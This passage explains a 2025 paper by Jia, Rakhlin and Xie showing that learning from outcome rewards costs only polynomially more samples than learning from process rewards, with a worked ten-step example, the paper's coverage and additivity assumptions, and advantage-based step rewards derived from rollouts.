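Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argued in 2025 that learning from outcome rewards instead of process rewards is less of a disadvantage than it seems, even though one number has to account for every step. Their paper, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, considers a learner with a fixed collection of attempts. It compares how many attempts the learner needs when it sees only the total reward of each one with how many it needs when it sees the reward for every step. They prove that the two numbers differ by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, for example with its square, rather than exponentially.

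A simplified case shows why totals can be enough. Suppose a solution has ten steps with two options at each, giving 1,024 possible solutions, and every option adds a fixed amount to the total. If the learner is given the total for one solution, and for ten others that each change a different step, it can calculate how much each change affects the total. It can then predict all 1,024 totals from those 11 examples, without being given the reward for any step. The main lemma in the paper extends this idea to cases where each step leads to a new state. A learned reward that predicts totals well on the collected attempts will also predict them well for a different policy, as long as the attempts cover the individual steps that policy takes.

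The result assumes that the total is the sum of the rewards for the steps, that each step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that the learner can represent the true rewards. Most importantly, it assumes that the collection contains every relevant step often enough. This is hard to satisfy for a language model if the state is everything it has written so far. Two solutions that differ in their first sentence then never share a state again, so covering the last step means covering the whole solution. In the example above, the learner could no longer combine what it had learned from different attempts.

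The coverage assumption also leaves out the search problem. The theorem applies once the collected attempts include enough good steps, but it doesn't explain how the agent would find them. If random play almost never succeeds, as on the addition machine, the attempts will probably all have a total reward of zero, and no method could learn from those totals which actions were correct. A reward for each correct action does help the agent find good steps.

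Jia and colleagues also show that a learner can derive a process reward from outcomes alone if it can try continuations from any point. The reward for a step is its advantage, or how much it changes the expected final reward. If the chance of success is 20 percent before a step and 50 percent after it, its reward is 0.3. This method needs no human labels, but if the model fails from every starting point, every step gets a reward of zero. A reference solution or a human annotator could still identify correct steps in that case.
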